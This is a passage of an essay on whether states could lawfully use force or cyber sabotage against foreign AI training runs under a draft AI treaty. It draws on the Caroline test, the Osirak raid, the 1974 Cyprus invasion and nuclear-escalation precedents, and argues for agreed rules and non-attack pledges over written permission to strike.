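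Many lawyers accept that a state can defend itself against an imminent attack, though some read Article 51 more narrowly. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state who protested after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. He wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run would rarely meet this test, because it can take weeks and its builder may not intend to attack anyone. A run would come closer if it were due to finish the next day and its own engineers expected to lose control of the result, but even then it would be hard to call the training an armed attack.

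The Council rejected preventive self-defence in the Osirak case. Israel said it had acted to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, but the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter. The Council passed no similar resolution after the strikes of June 2025, but this is weak evidence that the law has changed, because the United States could have vetoed one.

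Parties to the draft AI treaty might argue that joining it meant consenting to protective actions. Consent can make foreign force lawful, as when a government invites troops to help it, but a government can usually withdraw its invitation. Lawyers disagree about whether consent in a treaty still counts if the government objects at the time of the attack. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, so Article XII of the draft treaty can't override the Charter's ban on force. Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a rule that states cannot waive by agreement, and under the Vienna Convention a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void.

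Cyprus shows how badly such a clause can turn out. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new state's independence and constitution, and each reserved the right to take action solely to restore them. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The coup's leader resigned within days, but Turkish troops have remained since. Article XII bans permanent occupation, but that ban would likewise depend on the attacker complying.

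The legal case for acting without the Security Council is weakest against countries that never joined the treaty. A treaty can't impose duties on a country without its consent, so a non-party that trains a large model has not broken it. Even cyber sabotage that falls short of force would be hard to justify as a countermeasure. The parties could deny non-parties chips, as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) proposes. But their promise not to treat a strike as aggression would bind only the parties. The target could treat the strike as an armed attack, fight back and ask its allies for help.

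### When both sides have nuclear weapons

None of the countries in Scher and colleagues' precedents had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in the United States, could provoke nuclear retaliation. The United States has been cautious about such attacks before. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest, and the United States did not attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

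Cyber sabotage would kill fewer people, but the target state might misread it. If its armed forces also used the data centre, their commanders could not easily tell whether an intruder wanted to stop a training run or disable their defences before a larger attack.

The attacker could be wrong too, since Article XII lets it judge for itself whether its evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq over weapons programmes, but American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended them years before.

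Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. If American leaders believed China was weeks away from an uncontrollable superintelligence, they might attack even if the treaty forbade it. With agreed rules, each side would at least know what could provoke an attack, and an attacker that publicly stated its limited aims might persuade the target that no wider war was coming. A strike on a nuclear power also need not lead to nuclear war, as when India and Pakistan attacked each other's territory for four days in May 2025 and then stopped.

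This argument supports clear rules better than it supports permission to attack. The United States and China could agree on which acts they would treat as an emergency, such as expelling inspectors during a large training run, without declaring strikes lawful. Written permission might even make a crisis worse. Each government could suspect the other of looking for a pretext to attack, and respond by hiding its data centres or preparing to strike first.

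In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The United States and China could make the same promise about declared data centres, as long as inspectors keep their access. This would give both governments a reason to declare their sites and let the inspectors stay.
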